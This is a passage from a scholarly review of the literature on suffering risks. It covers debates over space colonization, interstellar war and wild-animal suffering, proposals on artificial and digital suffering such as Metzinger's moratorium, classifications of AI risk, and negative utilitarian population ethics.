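Such differences would destroy trust. Suppose two neighboring civilizations both want peace, but neither can be sure that the other does. If one builds defenses, the other cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, so it arms itself too, which seems to confirm the first one's fears. Scholars of international relations call this spiral the security dilemma.

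The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed that individuals in this position submit to a "Leviathan", a state with the power to punish anyone who used violence. Torres thinks that no cosmic Leviathan could work, because nothing travels faster than light. The table below shows how long people in various places would wait for an answer from Earth, and for help if a ship left as soon as their call arrived and flew at a quarter of the speed of light.

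| Place | Signal from Earth | Question and answer | Call for help until help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars (average distance) | 12 minutes | 25 minutes | Months, with present rockets |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 21 years |
| Epsilon Eridani | 10.5 years | 21 years | 52 years |
| Gliese 581 | 20.4 years | 41 years | 102 years |
| Andromeda Galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 12.5 million years |

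Police cannot keep order if they take a century to arrive. Torres also considers other ways of keeping the peace. As Danaher explains, some scholars believe that democracies rarely fight each other, or that trading partners rarely do, and nations on Earth have often kept the peace without a world government. Torres replies that nobody can guarantee that distant settlements will be democracies or have anything to trade.

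That leaves deterrence, the threat to destroy anyone who attacks. It kept the United States and the Soviet Union from nuclear war, but Torres gives two reasons why it would fail in space. With so many civilizations, a victim might not know who had attacked. And defenses have often lagged behind new weapons, so a first strike might leave nobody able to retaliate. The possible weapons include redirected asteroids, giant mirrors that focus sunlight, and perhaps a particle accelerator that could destabilize space itself. Without deterrence, a peaceful civilization might attack because it feared that its neighbor would attack later. Torres also imagines settlers who become extreme negative utilitarians and try to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer. Torres concludes that "every second of delayed colonization" is "immensely desirable".

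Most of this supports a fear of extinction better than it supports a fear of astronomical suffering. In the Nautilus summary, Torres concludes that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. But a weapon that kills everyone quickly also ends their suffering. War would be an s-risk only if it went on for a very long time without wiping out the people fighting it, and Torres does predict in the *Futures* paper that civilizations would live in perpetual anxiety. Torres also mentions a route to astronomical suffering that doesn't depend on war. With enough people spread over enough worlds, someone would probably simulate billions of minds in agony or create new ecosystems full of suffering animals.

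### Ćirković's objections

Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's paper by far the best of the recent arguments against settling space, then tries to show that it fails. He first argues that aggression, territoriality and favoritism toward relatives are products of natural selection. Torres's settlers would be postbiological, so Ćirković thinks natural selection would no longer govern their development. His example is the digital minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, who have no genes to pass on, can copy themselves easily, and live in a galaxy with room for everyone. Ćirković expects such societies to be much more peaceful than ours, and thinks anyone who predicts war among them must show that it would have some other cause.

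The objection from motives is weak for two reasons. First, Torres offers another cause of conflict, the security dilemma, which can trap civilizations that have no aggressive instincts because it only requires them to be uncertain about each other. Second, Ćirković himself brings selection back later in his paper. To show that settlers would not pursue every possible goal in equal numbers, he compares a civilization that tries to make as many spaceships as possible with one that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. He writes that the spaceship builders would win any realistic conflict and fill the universe with their own values. This is natural selection among civilizations, and it favors those that expand and win wars.

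Ćirković makes a stronger point about the different kinds of colonization. Signals take minutes or hours to cross the Solar System, years or decades to pass between neighboring stars, and millennia or more to cross the Galaxy. Torres's worst predictions require the longest delays. A colony on Mars would be within easy reach of Earth's governments, and Ćirković calls it naive to think that founding one would lead to new species and deadly war. Humanity would also have to settle places like Mars first, so Torres's argument is weakest against the only step anyone could take soon.

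Ćirković goes too far, though, when he compares the delays between neighboring stars to those in ancient empires. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, reports Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. Kohler suggests that a government can function only if a message takes no more than about three months to reach its most distant territory, and an army no more than about six. Proxima Centauri is far outside these limits. Even if a ship could somehow travel at 1.5 times the speed of light, it would take almost three years to get there.

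Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart all the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy would release. No known process could release that much. The destruction would also take at least ten million years, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

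He is right about this weapon, but settlers could fight terrible wars without it. A ship of 1,000 tonnes moving at a quarter of the speed of light has about 3 × 10²¹ joules of kinetic energy, as much as 700,000 one-megaton bombs. That is roughly 10²⁹ times less than the energy needed to pull a galaxy apart, but it would still do enormous damage to a planet. Any civilization that can send large ships to other stars at this speed could use them as weapons.

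Ćirković thinks that interstellar war would hardly ever be worth the trouble. The defenders would have a huge advantage in supplies and information, and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal. Even if settlers had claimed 99 percent of the stars in the Galaxy, billions would be left. People who wanted to spread a religion or ideology could do it by radio. Danaher similarly asks why we should care what our neighbors 200 light-years away are doing. An online essay, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, compares the situation to that of Europe and the Americas, which were once too far apart for war between them to be practical or worthwhile.

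These points make war for plunder or conversion unlikely. They are weaker arguments against war out of fear, since a frightened civilization might want to destroy its neighbor without taking anything. But striking first makes sense only if it removes the danger, and a civilization with settlements around many stars could survive the attack and strike back. Torres shows that catastrophic wars would be possible and that no government could prevent them, but this does not make them likely. Danaher argues that we should act on such possibilities only if they are reasonably plausible, because the same precaution would otherwise forbid many ordinary activities.

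Ćirković's harshest criticism is political. He reads Torres as claiming that settlement creates diversity and that diversity leads to war. Ćirković replies that technology will make people more diverse on Earth too, where enemies can reach each other much more easily. By Torres's reasoning, someone would have to suppress diversity on Earth, by force if necessary. Ćirković finds this repugnant and argues that atrocities such as the Holocaust and Stalin's purges came from attempts to impose uniformity.

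This misses an important part of Torres's argument, which is that diversity is especially dangerous in space because no government could keep the peace there. A government can do so on Earth, so Torres can accept diversity on Earth. The charge of authoritarianism is more convincing when applied to the proposed delay. Keeping humanity on Earth for centuries would require an extremely powerful authority that could stop every country and company that wanted to leave.

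Ćirković's last objection concerns extraterrestrial life. Torres assumes that no other species can colonize the universe, and Ćirković thinks it would be rash to bet humanity's future on that. If such species exist and Torres is right about war, Earth will be an easy target. If they exist and are peaceful, humanity will survive in something like a zoo, having given up its own future for nothing. Even if humanity is the first intelligent species in the Galaxy, a later one may settle it and cause more suffering than humanity would have.

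These are reasons not to give up on space forever, but not strong reasons to hurry. The same is true of natural disasters. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity is about 10⁻⁸ per year. Over the billion years for which Earth may remain habitable, we should expect about ten such impacts, so our descendants cannot stay here indefinitely. Torres agrees that they will have to leave before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. But waiting another thousand years would add an extinction risk from asteroids of only about one in 100,000. A case for leaving soon therefore has to rely on dangers that people create.

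Ćirković says little about Torres's examples of simulated minds and animals. He complains that Torres ignores the good that simulations could contain, and claims that this good would compensate for the suffering even on the most suffering-averse moral theories. That is false of negative utilitarianism and LTNU, which rule out such compensation. His paper is much more effective against the prediction of endless war than against the idea that a large enough civilization would contain terrible suffering somewhere.

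### Deudney and war within the Solar System

A critical review of Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020), published under the same title that year on the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams, says the book's main claim is that expansion into space will make human survival less likely. The reviewer disagreed, but urged supporters of space travel to study the book because an opponent may notice problems that allies never mention.

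The book is harder to answer than Torres's article in one respect, because many of the dangers it describes arise within the Solar System. Gottlieb lists six of them. Settlement could create new occasions for war, turn natural hazards into weapons, weaken controls on dangerous technology, make tyranny easier, produce alien species descended from humans, and lead to new threats that nobody has thought of yet. The most concrete danger is that a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it. Deudney responds to the objection that distance makes war pointless by arguing that, until travel becomes much faster, the Solar System will be "like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs."

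Gottlieb compares each danger with what would happen if humanity stayed on Earth. A network of bases across the Solar System could deflect natural asteroids sooner and more reliably, so the overall risk of an impact might fall even if people could then cause one deliberately. Gottlieb also argues that people will modify their bodies and build dangerous AI whether or not they settle space, and that it might be safer to do some of that research far from Earth. Gottlieb is less confident about war and concludes that it may be a real problem. In James S. A. Corey's *The Expanse* novels, for example, people born in the asteroid belt become so different from people on Earth that they no longer want a common government, and they eventually bombard Earth with asteroids.

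Gottlieb counts Deudney among those who warn of s-risks, but the passages he quotes from Deudney are about catastrophic and existential risk. A tyranny or a permanent war might involve enormous suffering, but Deudney's main concern is survival. His book suggests that he, a scholar of international relations, reached related questions independently rather than by taking up the idea of an s-risk. The philosopher Ian Stoner also seems to have reached such questions independently. In a paper on Mars colonies, he questions whether every form of human survival is desirable, and he knows of only two earlier publications that discuss the matter in a similar way.

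### Which societies would settle space?

*Risks of space colonization* (Kovic 2021), also published in *Futures*, reached a different conclusion from Torres. Kovic, an independent researcher, regards colonization as humanity's best chance of long-term survival and a way for more people to enjoy good lives. But he warns that it could go wrong through bad priorities, conflict, or unintended moral catastrophes. Some of these outcomes could outweigh all the good humanity might achieve by orders of magnitude. He argues from a weakly negative utilitarian view, in which suffering counts for more than happiness but happiness can still outweigh it. Governments have made almost no progress in decades on rules for governing space, so he recommends working on these now instead of delaying colonization.

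Gottlieb, a philosopher at Texas Tech University, defended space colonization before he wrote about s-risks. Stoner had argued that settling Mars would wrongly damage a place of scientific interest. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), Gottlieb replied that the need to protect humanity from extinction could justify the damage. Three years later, he asked what kind of society would build a settlement for that purpose.

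Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, argues that democracies are unlikely to colonize space in time to protect humanity from extinction, because voters care much less about the distant future than about the present. If we discount future well-being at five percent a year, a benefit in 100 years is worth only 0.76 percent of the same benefit today. In one telephone survey, people were willing to give up 45 lives a century from now to save one life today. But a colony that could keep humanity going would need around a million people, by Gottlieb's estimate, and it would take at least a hundred years to set up enough food production for them on Mars. Gottlieb rejects the Apollo program as a counterexample, arguing that its real purpose was to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon and that public interest faded soon afterward.

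Gottlieb sees two main ways colonization could happen anyway. In an emergency, such as the discovery of an asteroid that would hit Earth in three years, governments would rush to build a colony and would probably make serious mistakes. Colonization could also be led by a government that cares about the distant future for bad reasons, such as a totalitarian party that wants to stay in power forever. It might be very good at settling space, but the settlers would be miserable. The conditions that make colonization most likely may therefore also make s-risks most likely. Gottlieb recommends giving future generations more influence in democracies through institutions such as citizens' assemblies whose only job is to represent them.

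Even if a colony started badly for the reasons Gottlieb gives, it would not yet be an s-risk. If a million people lived on Mars at any one time, each for 50 years, it would take about five million years for as many people to have lived there as have ever lived on Earth. The suffering could become astronomical only if the same regime later controlled a much larger civilization. Other writers can cite Gottlieb's paper without adopting this argument. *We the Living* (Ćirković 2026) defends space settlement against cultural critics who object to advocates saying "we" for all humanity, and it cites the paper as an example of the argument that settlement protects us from extinction.

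### Gottlieb's framework

In the 2023 chapter, Gottlieb offers a framework for deciding whether to settle space. It relies on two numbers, which he takes from later work by Althaus. One is a person's exchange rate between suffering and happiness, as in Althaus and Gloor's essay. People can find their own rate by imagining a new world in which 100 people suffer terribly and everyone else lives in a utopia, and asking how many would have to live in the utopia before they would be willing to create this world. An answer of 100,000 gives a rate of 1,000 to one. The other number is the ratio of good to bad that the person expects in the future. Under the framework, someone should favor preventing extinction if this ratio is higher than their exchange rate, and preventing s-risks if it is lower.

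The framework explains why people can accept the same predictions and still disagree about colonization. But the choice between making survival more likely and reducing suffering also depends on how much each kind of work can achieve. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and if it does, the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If each unit of suffering counts double, survival is worth 100 − 20 = 80 units. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.8 units of expected value, while preventing a tenth of the suffering adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units. Reducing suffering is the better choice in this example even though the future is very good. The future's expected value is enough to settle the choice only if the future is bad on balance, because making survival more likely would then do harm.

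Gottlieb is fairly optimistic about the ratio. Like West, he expects better technology to reduce suffering. He adds that space settlement might speed this up, because keeping cows and chickens in a colony would be so impractical that settlers would have a strong reason to grow meat from cells.

He also thinks that colonies could protect humanity from many disasters, since an event that destroys one settlement need not affect the others. They would give little protection against a hostile AI, which could reach them all, and they would be expensive. But the cost of reaching orbit has fallen from $54,500 per kilogram on the space shuttle to under $3,000 on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

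Kovic's example of an unintended catastrophe shows how the framework applies. In it, Earth has ten billion people living about as well as today. Two billion people on Venus have chronic breathing problems because an attempt to make the planet habitable failed. Another 500,000 people on Mars are even worse off, with muscle and bone disease and radiation damage. Gottlieb replies that as long as the lives on Venus and Mars are worth living, most moral theories will rank this future above one in which nobody left Earth. Someone with a high exchange rate could disagree.

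Gottlieb also changes what counts as an s-risk. He points out that settling space would almost certainly increase suffering, because there would be far more people and nearly everyone suffers at some point. If a civilization grew to 10¹⁸ people and severe suffering remained as common as it has been so far, they would experience about ten million times as much of it as all the humans who have ever lived. On the usual definition, even a happy civilization could therefore count as an s-risk if it were large enough. To avoid this, Gottlieb calls suffering astronomical only if lives are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. His definition excludes Sotala's example of one suffering galaxy beside 500 happy ones, which most writers on s-risks would want to include.

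When pressed, Gottlieb says that we should colonize space, but he is not confident in the assumptions behind that answer.

### Wild animals on other planets

Tomasik had included the spread of wild animals among the ways settling space could multiply suffering, and this could happen without war, tyranny or cruelty. Settlers might terraform a planet, changing it until life from Earth can survive there, or practice directed panspermia, deliberately sending microbes to lifeless worlds, where animals could eventually evolve. In an essay salvaged from an unfinished conference paper, Tomasik compared future settlers to the God of theology, who has to explain why there is so much cruelty in nature.

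*Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021) is a full version of the argument, published in a philosophy journal. In it, O'Brien, then a doctoral student at Oxford, argues that a mission to seed other planets would probably do more harm than good if it led to sentient animals. On Earth most wild animals die young, often from hunger, disease or predators. O'Brien attributes this to natural selection, which favors scarcity and conflict, and so expects the same on other planets. He also raises an objection that doesn't require adding up pleasure and pain. He argues that people who create sentient beings have duties to look after them, and that those who send microbes to a distant planet could never fulfill these duties. Before publishing, O'Brien discussed the subject with Claudius Gros and Michael Mautner, two scientists who have proposed such missions.

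When Torres raised the suffering of wild animals, Ćirković replied that it would continue on Earth and elsewhere if humanity died out. A recent draft paper, *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, finds the point of this reply unclear. The reply might be a version of the objection that if wild animals' lives are too bad to create, we ought to kill the animals that already exist. The draft rejects that objection with an analogy. It is wrong to conceive a child while planning to abandon it, but nobody concludes from this that we should kill orphans.

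The strongest defense of seeding planets is that life has value apart from how anyone feels. In *The cosmic significance of directed panspermia*, Sivula (2022) argues that whether we should spread life depends partly on which theory of environmental value is correct and partly on how common life is nearby. If life is valuable in itself and very rare, spreading it could be worth a great deal. But Sivula treats the risk of increasing suffering in the Galaxy as a serious objection. In a later paper, he adds that it might be reckless to create something we know to be bad for the sake of something only plausibly good.

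The draft also questions whether anyone can show that wild animals' lives contain more suffering than pleasure, or the reverse. It concludes that this uncertainty is a reason to wait, because life would be extremely difficult to remove from a planet once established, while a civilization that waits can change its mind later.

A single new biosphere would not be an s-risk under the usual definition. Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years, so a planet with as many animals would take about that long to match Earth's total suffering. A thousand such planets would match it in about half a million years. Microbes sent to a lifeless world might need billions of years to evolve into animals, if they ever did. The danger is greatest if settlers transform many planets and stock them with animals directly. Some writers outside the dispute over war have reached the same conclusion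 about scale. The draft quotes a 2023 book by the philosopher Catia Faria, who warns that spreading life to other planets would probably multiply suffering "on an astronomical scale".

Academic work on the subject has continued. O'Brien (2024) argues in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* that the basic case for longtermism applies to animals at least as well as to humans, and that longtermists are wrong to neglect them. Soryl and Sandberg's *To seed or not to seed* (2025), published in the space science and engineering journal *Acta Astronautica*, estimates the ethical value of directed panspermia and lists "suffering risk" among its keywords. The term reached space engineers through Sandberg, who had long worked with Bostrom at Oxford.

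*The Case Against The Stars*, a later book that Peppiatt wrote during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, also argues for delay, but without Torres's predictions about war. Peppiatt argues that we should not take an irreversible step now if it carries a real risk of catastrophe, we cannot yet reliably prevent that catastrophe, and we would not lose comparable benefits by waiting. Peppiatt thinks that founding independent colonies, seeding planets and creating vast digital populations all meet these conditions.

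The condition about the harm of waiting is the most doubtful, because humanity might die out before it leaves Earth. Gottlieb cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is one in six. But Ord attributes more than half of that risk to AI, against which colonies would offer little protection. And if a self-sufficient colony on Mars would take at least a century to build, it would come too late for most of the other dangers in Ord's estimate. A delay would do more harm in later centuries, if they are equally dangerous.

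## From 2019: AI ethics and classifications of AI risk

Writers on AI ethics took up the term "suffering risk" in 2019 but changed its meaning. Umbrello and Sorgner (2019), in *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering*, quote the Foundational Research Institute's definition, which requires suffering on an astronomical scale, and cite Althaus and Gloor's essay and Sotala and Gloor's article. They then discuss whether a robot could suffer at all, without asking how many robots there would be.

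Umbrello worked at the University of Turin and Sorgner at John Cabot University in Rome. Both also listed an affiliation with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank that Bostrom had helped found but that was not part of effective altruism. Their paper in the journal *Philosophies* is therefore better evidence that the term had spread than anything the suffering-focused organizations published.

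### Can a machine suffer without being conscious?

The paper is about embodied AI, which senses and acts on the physical world through a body. Umbrello and Sorgner expect such systems to become important because a program with no body handles situations its designers did not foresee poorly, while a robot can learn from its surroundings. They describe these robots using the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles's distinction between cognition and consciousness. The brain interprets and filters information before any of it reaches awareness, and Hayles calls this nonconscious cognition. For example, in a well-known experiment, people counting passes in a basketball video often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit in plain view. On Hayles's account, machines that interpret information are cognitive in the same sense.

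Umbrello and Sorgner need a kind of suffering that does not depend on physical pain to connect cognition to suffering. They think that pain may require biological tissue, in which case an ethics based on the capacity for pain would give no weight to any machine, even a perfect copy of a human mind. They draw on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who understands dignity as not being humiliated. A humiliated person realizes that others deny them the value they place on themselves. Umbrello and Sorgner call this realization a pain of cognition, not of consciousness, and suggest that a robot could have it. For example, if a care robot gives a patient a prognosis and the patient ignores its advice, the robot might take this as a punishment because it debases the robot's reason for being.

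It is hard to see how a robot could suffer in this way without being conscious. A care robot could record that a patient had ignored its advice and that this conflicted with its goals. But a chess program also records that its position has become worse, and hardly anyone thinks it suffers. The robot might differ because being ignored feels bad to it, but then it is conscious. If it differs only in having a more elaborate model of itself, we still need to know why a mismatch in that model amounts to suffering.

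The evidence from humans doesn't settle this. The gorilla experiment suggests the brain can process things without our noticing them, but not that they can hurt us. Umbrello and Sorgner also mention signs that fetuses feel pain from about 20 weeks, before their brains have fully developed. But a fetus that felt pain would be conscious to that extent, so the example would show only that consciousness requires a less developed brain than we thought. They add that fetuses without a brain react the same way, which suggests the reactions are reflexes.

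The more modest claim that we might wrong a robot that feels nothing would be coherent. Someone could hold it if they accept Sorgner's argument, made elsewhere, that a being can be a person without being sentient. But that would be a risk of mistreating machines, not of suffering. The two philosophers call their proposal wholly speculative and admit that they have no full account of suffering outside consciousness and no practical way to recognize it.

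This admission undermines their main advice to designers, which is to compare designs by how much suffering each would lead to, because designers can't compare a kind of suffering that nobody can detect. They also warn against building AI from living tissue, since the clearest cases of suffering are in biological nervous systems. That is sensible, but their reason concerns conscious suffering. Finally, they want people to be able to inspect how machines interact, because machines might form hierarchies and humiliate one another without people noticing.

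One of the main reasons to doubt that suffering subroutines will ever exist is that software may never be conscious. If suffering did not require consciousness, this reason would carry little weight, which would have large consequences for s-risks. Umbrello and Sorgner don't draw this conclusion.

### Metzinger's second explosion of suffering

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who works on consciousness and the self, raised a concern much closer to the original one. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He calls the creation of conscious experience in machines "synthetic phenomenology".

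He thinks one explosion of suffering has already happened on Earth. As evolution produced complex nervous systems, it created enormous numbers of animals with experiences they would have avoided if they could. A second might happen in machines. More than 108 billion humans have lived, and conscious machines could one day far outnumber them, although there might be none for centuries. Companies may have a commercial reason to create suffering, if it makes AI systems learn faster. At most a few million people, including researchers and lawmakers, will have any real influence over what happens, and many of them are already alive.

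The argument for the ban has a simple structure:

- We should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
- Artificial consciousness could increase it dramatically and irrevocably.
- We cannot calculate this risk, because we have no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals.
- Taking an incalculable risk of this size is unethical, so we should stop until we understand it better.

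Metzinger therefore wants the ban to be accompanied by a research program, whose results could lead governments to lift it early or extend it. He starts by proposing four conditions that any being must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must have states that it wants to end. And it must be unable to experience these states as mere representations, which is why we cannot step back from a pain by reflecting that our brain produces it. He claims that each condition is necessary, but not that the four together are enough.

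Metzinger's consciousness condition, that "any unconscious system is unable to suffer," contradicts Umbrello and Sorgner. He agrees with them that a machine might suffer from disrespect, for example on discovering that its makers regard it as a commodity, but he thinks only a conscious machine could. He leaves open whether an unconscious machine could assert its own dignity, so on his account the care robot might demand respect from its patients and feel nothing when they refused.

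If all four conditions are necessary, engineers could prevent suffering by ensuring that a machine fails to meet just one. A robot might register damage and avoid it, but experience its model of itself as only a model, and so never identify with the damage. Metzinger cites Agarwal and Edelman, who warn that such a design would need more computing power. If machines that suffer are cheaper to run, this creates the competition problem that Sotala and Gloor described.

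The ban's scope is less clear. A laboratory that tried to build a conscious machine would obviously violate it. But without a theory of consciousness, a company that trained large AI systems for ordinary purposes could say it was not knowingly risking anything. If any serious chance of consciousness counted as a known risk, the ban might stop most work on advanced AI. Metzinger also sees that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might itself create the first instances of it, and that knowing how suffering works could help malicious people produce more.

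Someone who accepts the total view might object that the chance to create vast numbers of happy minds is a very good reason to take the risk. Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, but a supporter of the ban could rely on Bostrom's argument about delay instead. If a good future could last for billions of years, waiting until 2050 would lose almost none of it.

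*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the proposal as it stands, arguing that it rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. The reply describes the danger as an explosion of human-like suffering. Metzinger's argument does not require the suffering to be human-like, since he expects that machines could suffer in ways we cannot imagine.

Metzinger says politicians have shown little interest in the question. From 2018 to 2020 he belonged to an expert group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. He reports that the group removed artificial suffering, superintelligence and machines that make their own moral judgments from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw any serious treatment of long-term risks as bad for marketing.

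### Did Metzinger draw on the work on s-risks?

Metzinger never uses the term s-risk in the 2021 paper and doesn't cite Althaus, Gloor, Sotala or Tomasik. He traces his worry to his own book *The Ego Tunnel* (2009), which came out two years before Tomasik's essay on astronomical suffering, so he clearly did not get the basic idea from the literature on s-risks. In *What If They Need To Suffer?* (2015), published a year before Althaus and Gloor's essay, he asked whether every advanced intelligence has to suffer or whether suffering is an accident of how evolution made us.

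He had ties to the people who wrote that literature, however. In 2015 he wrote a policy paper on AI for the Effective Altruism Foundation, with co-authors including Althaus and Gloor. In the 2021 paper he cites *Suffering-Focused Ethics* by Magnus Vinding, who has written for the Center for Reducing Suffering, to support two of his moral premises: that preventing suffering takes priority over increasing happiness, and that we should not risk adding to the total amount of suffering. He also credits Vinding with the point about malicious people. Metzinger is best described as having arrived at the problem independently and later taken part of his moral argument from the originating community.

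His second explosion would also not necessarily be an s-risk. An s-risk involves vastly more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far, while an explosion as large as the first would add only about the same amount again. He says the second explosion could be worse than the first in scale and intensity, so the worst cases he has in mind would qualify.

### Digital suffering

Adam Bradley and Brad Saad come closer to the definition of suffering risks without relying on the term. Saad (2023), in *Digital Suffering*, introduces their paper, which appeared in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*. The paper had support from Utrecht University, the Future of Humanity Institute (which Bostrom directed at Oxford) and the Sentience Institute (a think tank that studies attitudes to animals and digital minds). Bradley and Saad argue that digital suffering could soon exceed all the suffering of living creatures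 in the planet's history, and they cite Gloor's 2016 report and Tomasik when presenting the problem.

They describe three ways this could happen. Digital minds could become cheap and therefore numerous, run much faster than brains, or be capable of worse kinds of suffering than any animal. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would experience 80 years in about 42 minutes. In about nine years, a million such minds would live as many 80-year lives as there have been humans. Counting animals would raise the total that digital minds had to exceed, but the example shows that an s-risk might not require anyone to leave Earth.

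Saad and Bradley propose building advanced digital minds only if we can know what they experience. They imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. If the final silicon brain had very different experiences from the original, then at some stage swapping a few parts back and forth would make the person's experience flip, say from red to green, without the person noticing. They find this implausible and conclude that the silicon brain would have much the same experiences as the human one. We could then monitor the silicon brain for the states that accompany suffering in humans and prevent those states.

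The proposal favors detailed copies of human brains over the kind of AI companies now build, which works too differently from our brains to pass the test. This is a serious limitation, because a safe method for copying brains doesn't address the risks from the systems people are actually making. The authors recognize that their rule is very restrictive and may be hard to get adopted.

Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, asks how to make decisions while deeply uncertain whether AI systems can suffer. According to a summary by PAIR, a center for philosophy and AI research in Germany where Dung was a fellow, the danger is that people may soon create sentient systems and could then copy them easily, causing massive suffering. Dung favors combining expected value maximization with public or collective deliberation. Maximizing expected value alone could require burdensome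 precautions for systems that almost certainly feel nothing, because a large enough number of copies can outweigh a very small probability of suffering.

Dung uses the phrase "AI suffering risk", which a search for "suffering risk" would find, but the phrase means only a risk that AI systems will suffer, on any scale. This idea is related to that of an s-risk but broader. The paper's references include Metzinger, Saad and Bradley, and an essay by Tomasik on whether simple learning programs matter morally, but neither of the two works that set out the concept of an s-risk.

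### Suffering in lists of AI risks

Lists and classifications of AI risks also help show whether researchers have adopted the concept of suffering risks, because anyone who writes one must decide whether to give suffering its own category. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy divides the worst outcomes of advanced AI into extinction risks, suffering risks and what he calls ikigai risks, after the Japanese word for a sense of purpose in life. In an ikigai catastrophe, people are safe and comfortable but have lost their reasons for living because machines do everything better. Yampolskiy already knew the term "suffering risks", since he had been a guest editor of the *Informatica* issue that contained Sotala and Gloor's article, so his classification is not evidence that the term had reached new researchers.

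Grey and Segerie (2025), of the French Center for AI Safety, wrote *The AI Risk Spectrum* as a chapter of an AI safety textbook. They classify risks by cause (misuse, misaligned AI or the effects of AI on society as a whole) and by severity, from harm to individuals up to existential catastrophe. They mention s-risks only in a note marked as optional, next to another on ikigai risks that cites Yampolskiy. They give examples such as trillions of digital minds forced to work in terrible conditions, and say that these may seem like science fiction but that some researchers think they deserve attention.

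The note cites three works, all from the originating community: Althaus and Gloor's essay, a 2017 piece by Tobias Baumann, and DiGiovanni's guide. But it departs from them in two ways. It treats s-risks as a special class of existential risks, although Althaus and Gloor argued that an s-risk need not be existential. It also compares the suffering with all the suffering in human history, which leaves out animals and so makes the threshold much easier to reach.

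S-risks fit badly into this classification, regardless of how likely they are, because any of the three kinds of cause could lead to one. A cruel ruler could misuse AI, an AI could have almost the right values, or competition could favor workers that suffer. Grey and Segerie also measure severity by how many people a disaster affects and whether humanity can recover, so a disaster in which humans flourished while trillions of digital minds suffered might not register on their scale. Their chart of severity, adapted from Bostrom's, stops at "crushing" and has no "hellish" level.

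Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, instead rank AI suffering as the most significant of four dangers, above loss of human control, geopolitical instability, and people becoming crueler to each other because they are used to mistreating machines. They compare these dangers across four scenarios, which depend on whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes that it is. In the worst scenario, AI is conscious but people think it is not, so nobody sees any reason to protect it. Like Metzinger, they recommend that nobody try to build conscious AI.

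They express the danger as a formula:

net suffering risk = *p* × *n* × *d*

Here *p* is the probability that a type of AI system is conscious, *n* is the number of such systems, and *d* is how much each might suffer. If a type has a one in a thousand chance of being conscious and there are ten billion such systems, the expected number of conscious systems is ten million. The word "net" is misleading because the formula does not subtract happiness, so it cannot identify a net suffering outcome in Sotala and Gloor's sense.

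Fernandez and colleagues warn of suffering on an unprecedented scale, possibly greater than that of the animals people use for food and research. But the populations they mention are in the billions, and people slaughter tens of billions of land animals every year. A few billion AI systems would create an s-risk only if they suffered for a very long time, very intensely, or at a far greater speed than biological minds. The danger Fernandez and colleagues rank first could therefore be a moral catastrophe long before it became an s-risk.

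Fernandez and colleagues complain that other lists of AI risks neglect AI suffering. A well-known overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues does not mention it, and the campaign group PauseAI puts it last. To support their case, Fernandez and colleagues cite Metzinger, Dung, and Saad and Bradley, but not the papers that introduced s-risks. So by 2024, a writer could rely on philosophers of mind to treat vast AI suffering as the gravest danger from AI, and encounter the s-risk literature only in those philosophers' references.

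## From 2019: population ethics and suffering that nothing can outweigh

Forecasts about digital minds cannot settle whether a future with vast suffering would be worse than extinction, because the answer also depends on whether other people's happiness can make up for the suffering. On the total view, enough happiness always can. Negative utilitarianism holds that no amount can, and many philosophers have dismissed the theory because it seems to favor destroying the world. Two papers reopened the question. Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) answers the world-destruction objection by arguing that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar one. Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (2022) derives lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU), the view that no amount of happiness can make up for some very deep suffering, from five assumptions that each look plausible.

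### The world destruction argument

According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection in 1955, three years before R. N. Smart, against his own view that good things cannot make up for some evils. Most later critics of negative utilitarianism have preferred another consequentialist theory, usually traditional utilitarianism, under which we should choose the act with the best outcome on the total view. Knutsson compares this theory with negative utilitarianism in five cases where someone could kill everyone.

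| Case | What someone could do | Theory that implies it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain a little suffering | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when the future would contain more suffering than happiness | Traditional |
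| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Do the same in a paradise without any suffering | Traditional |

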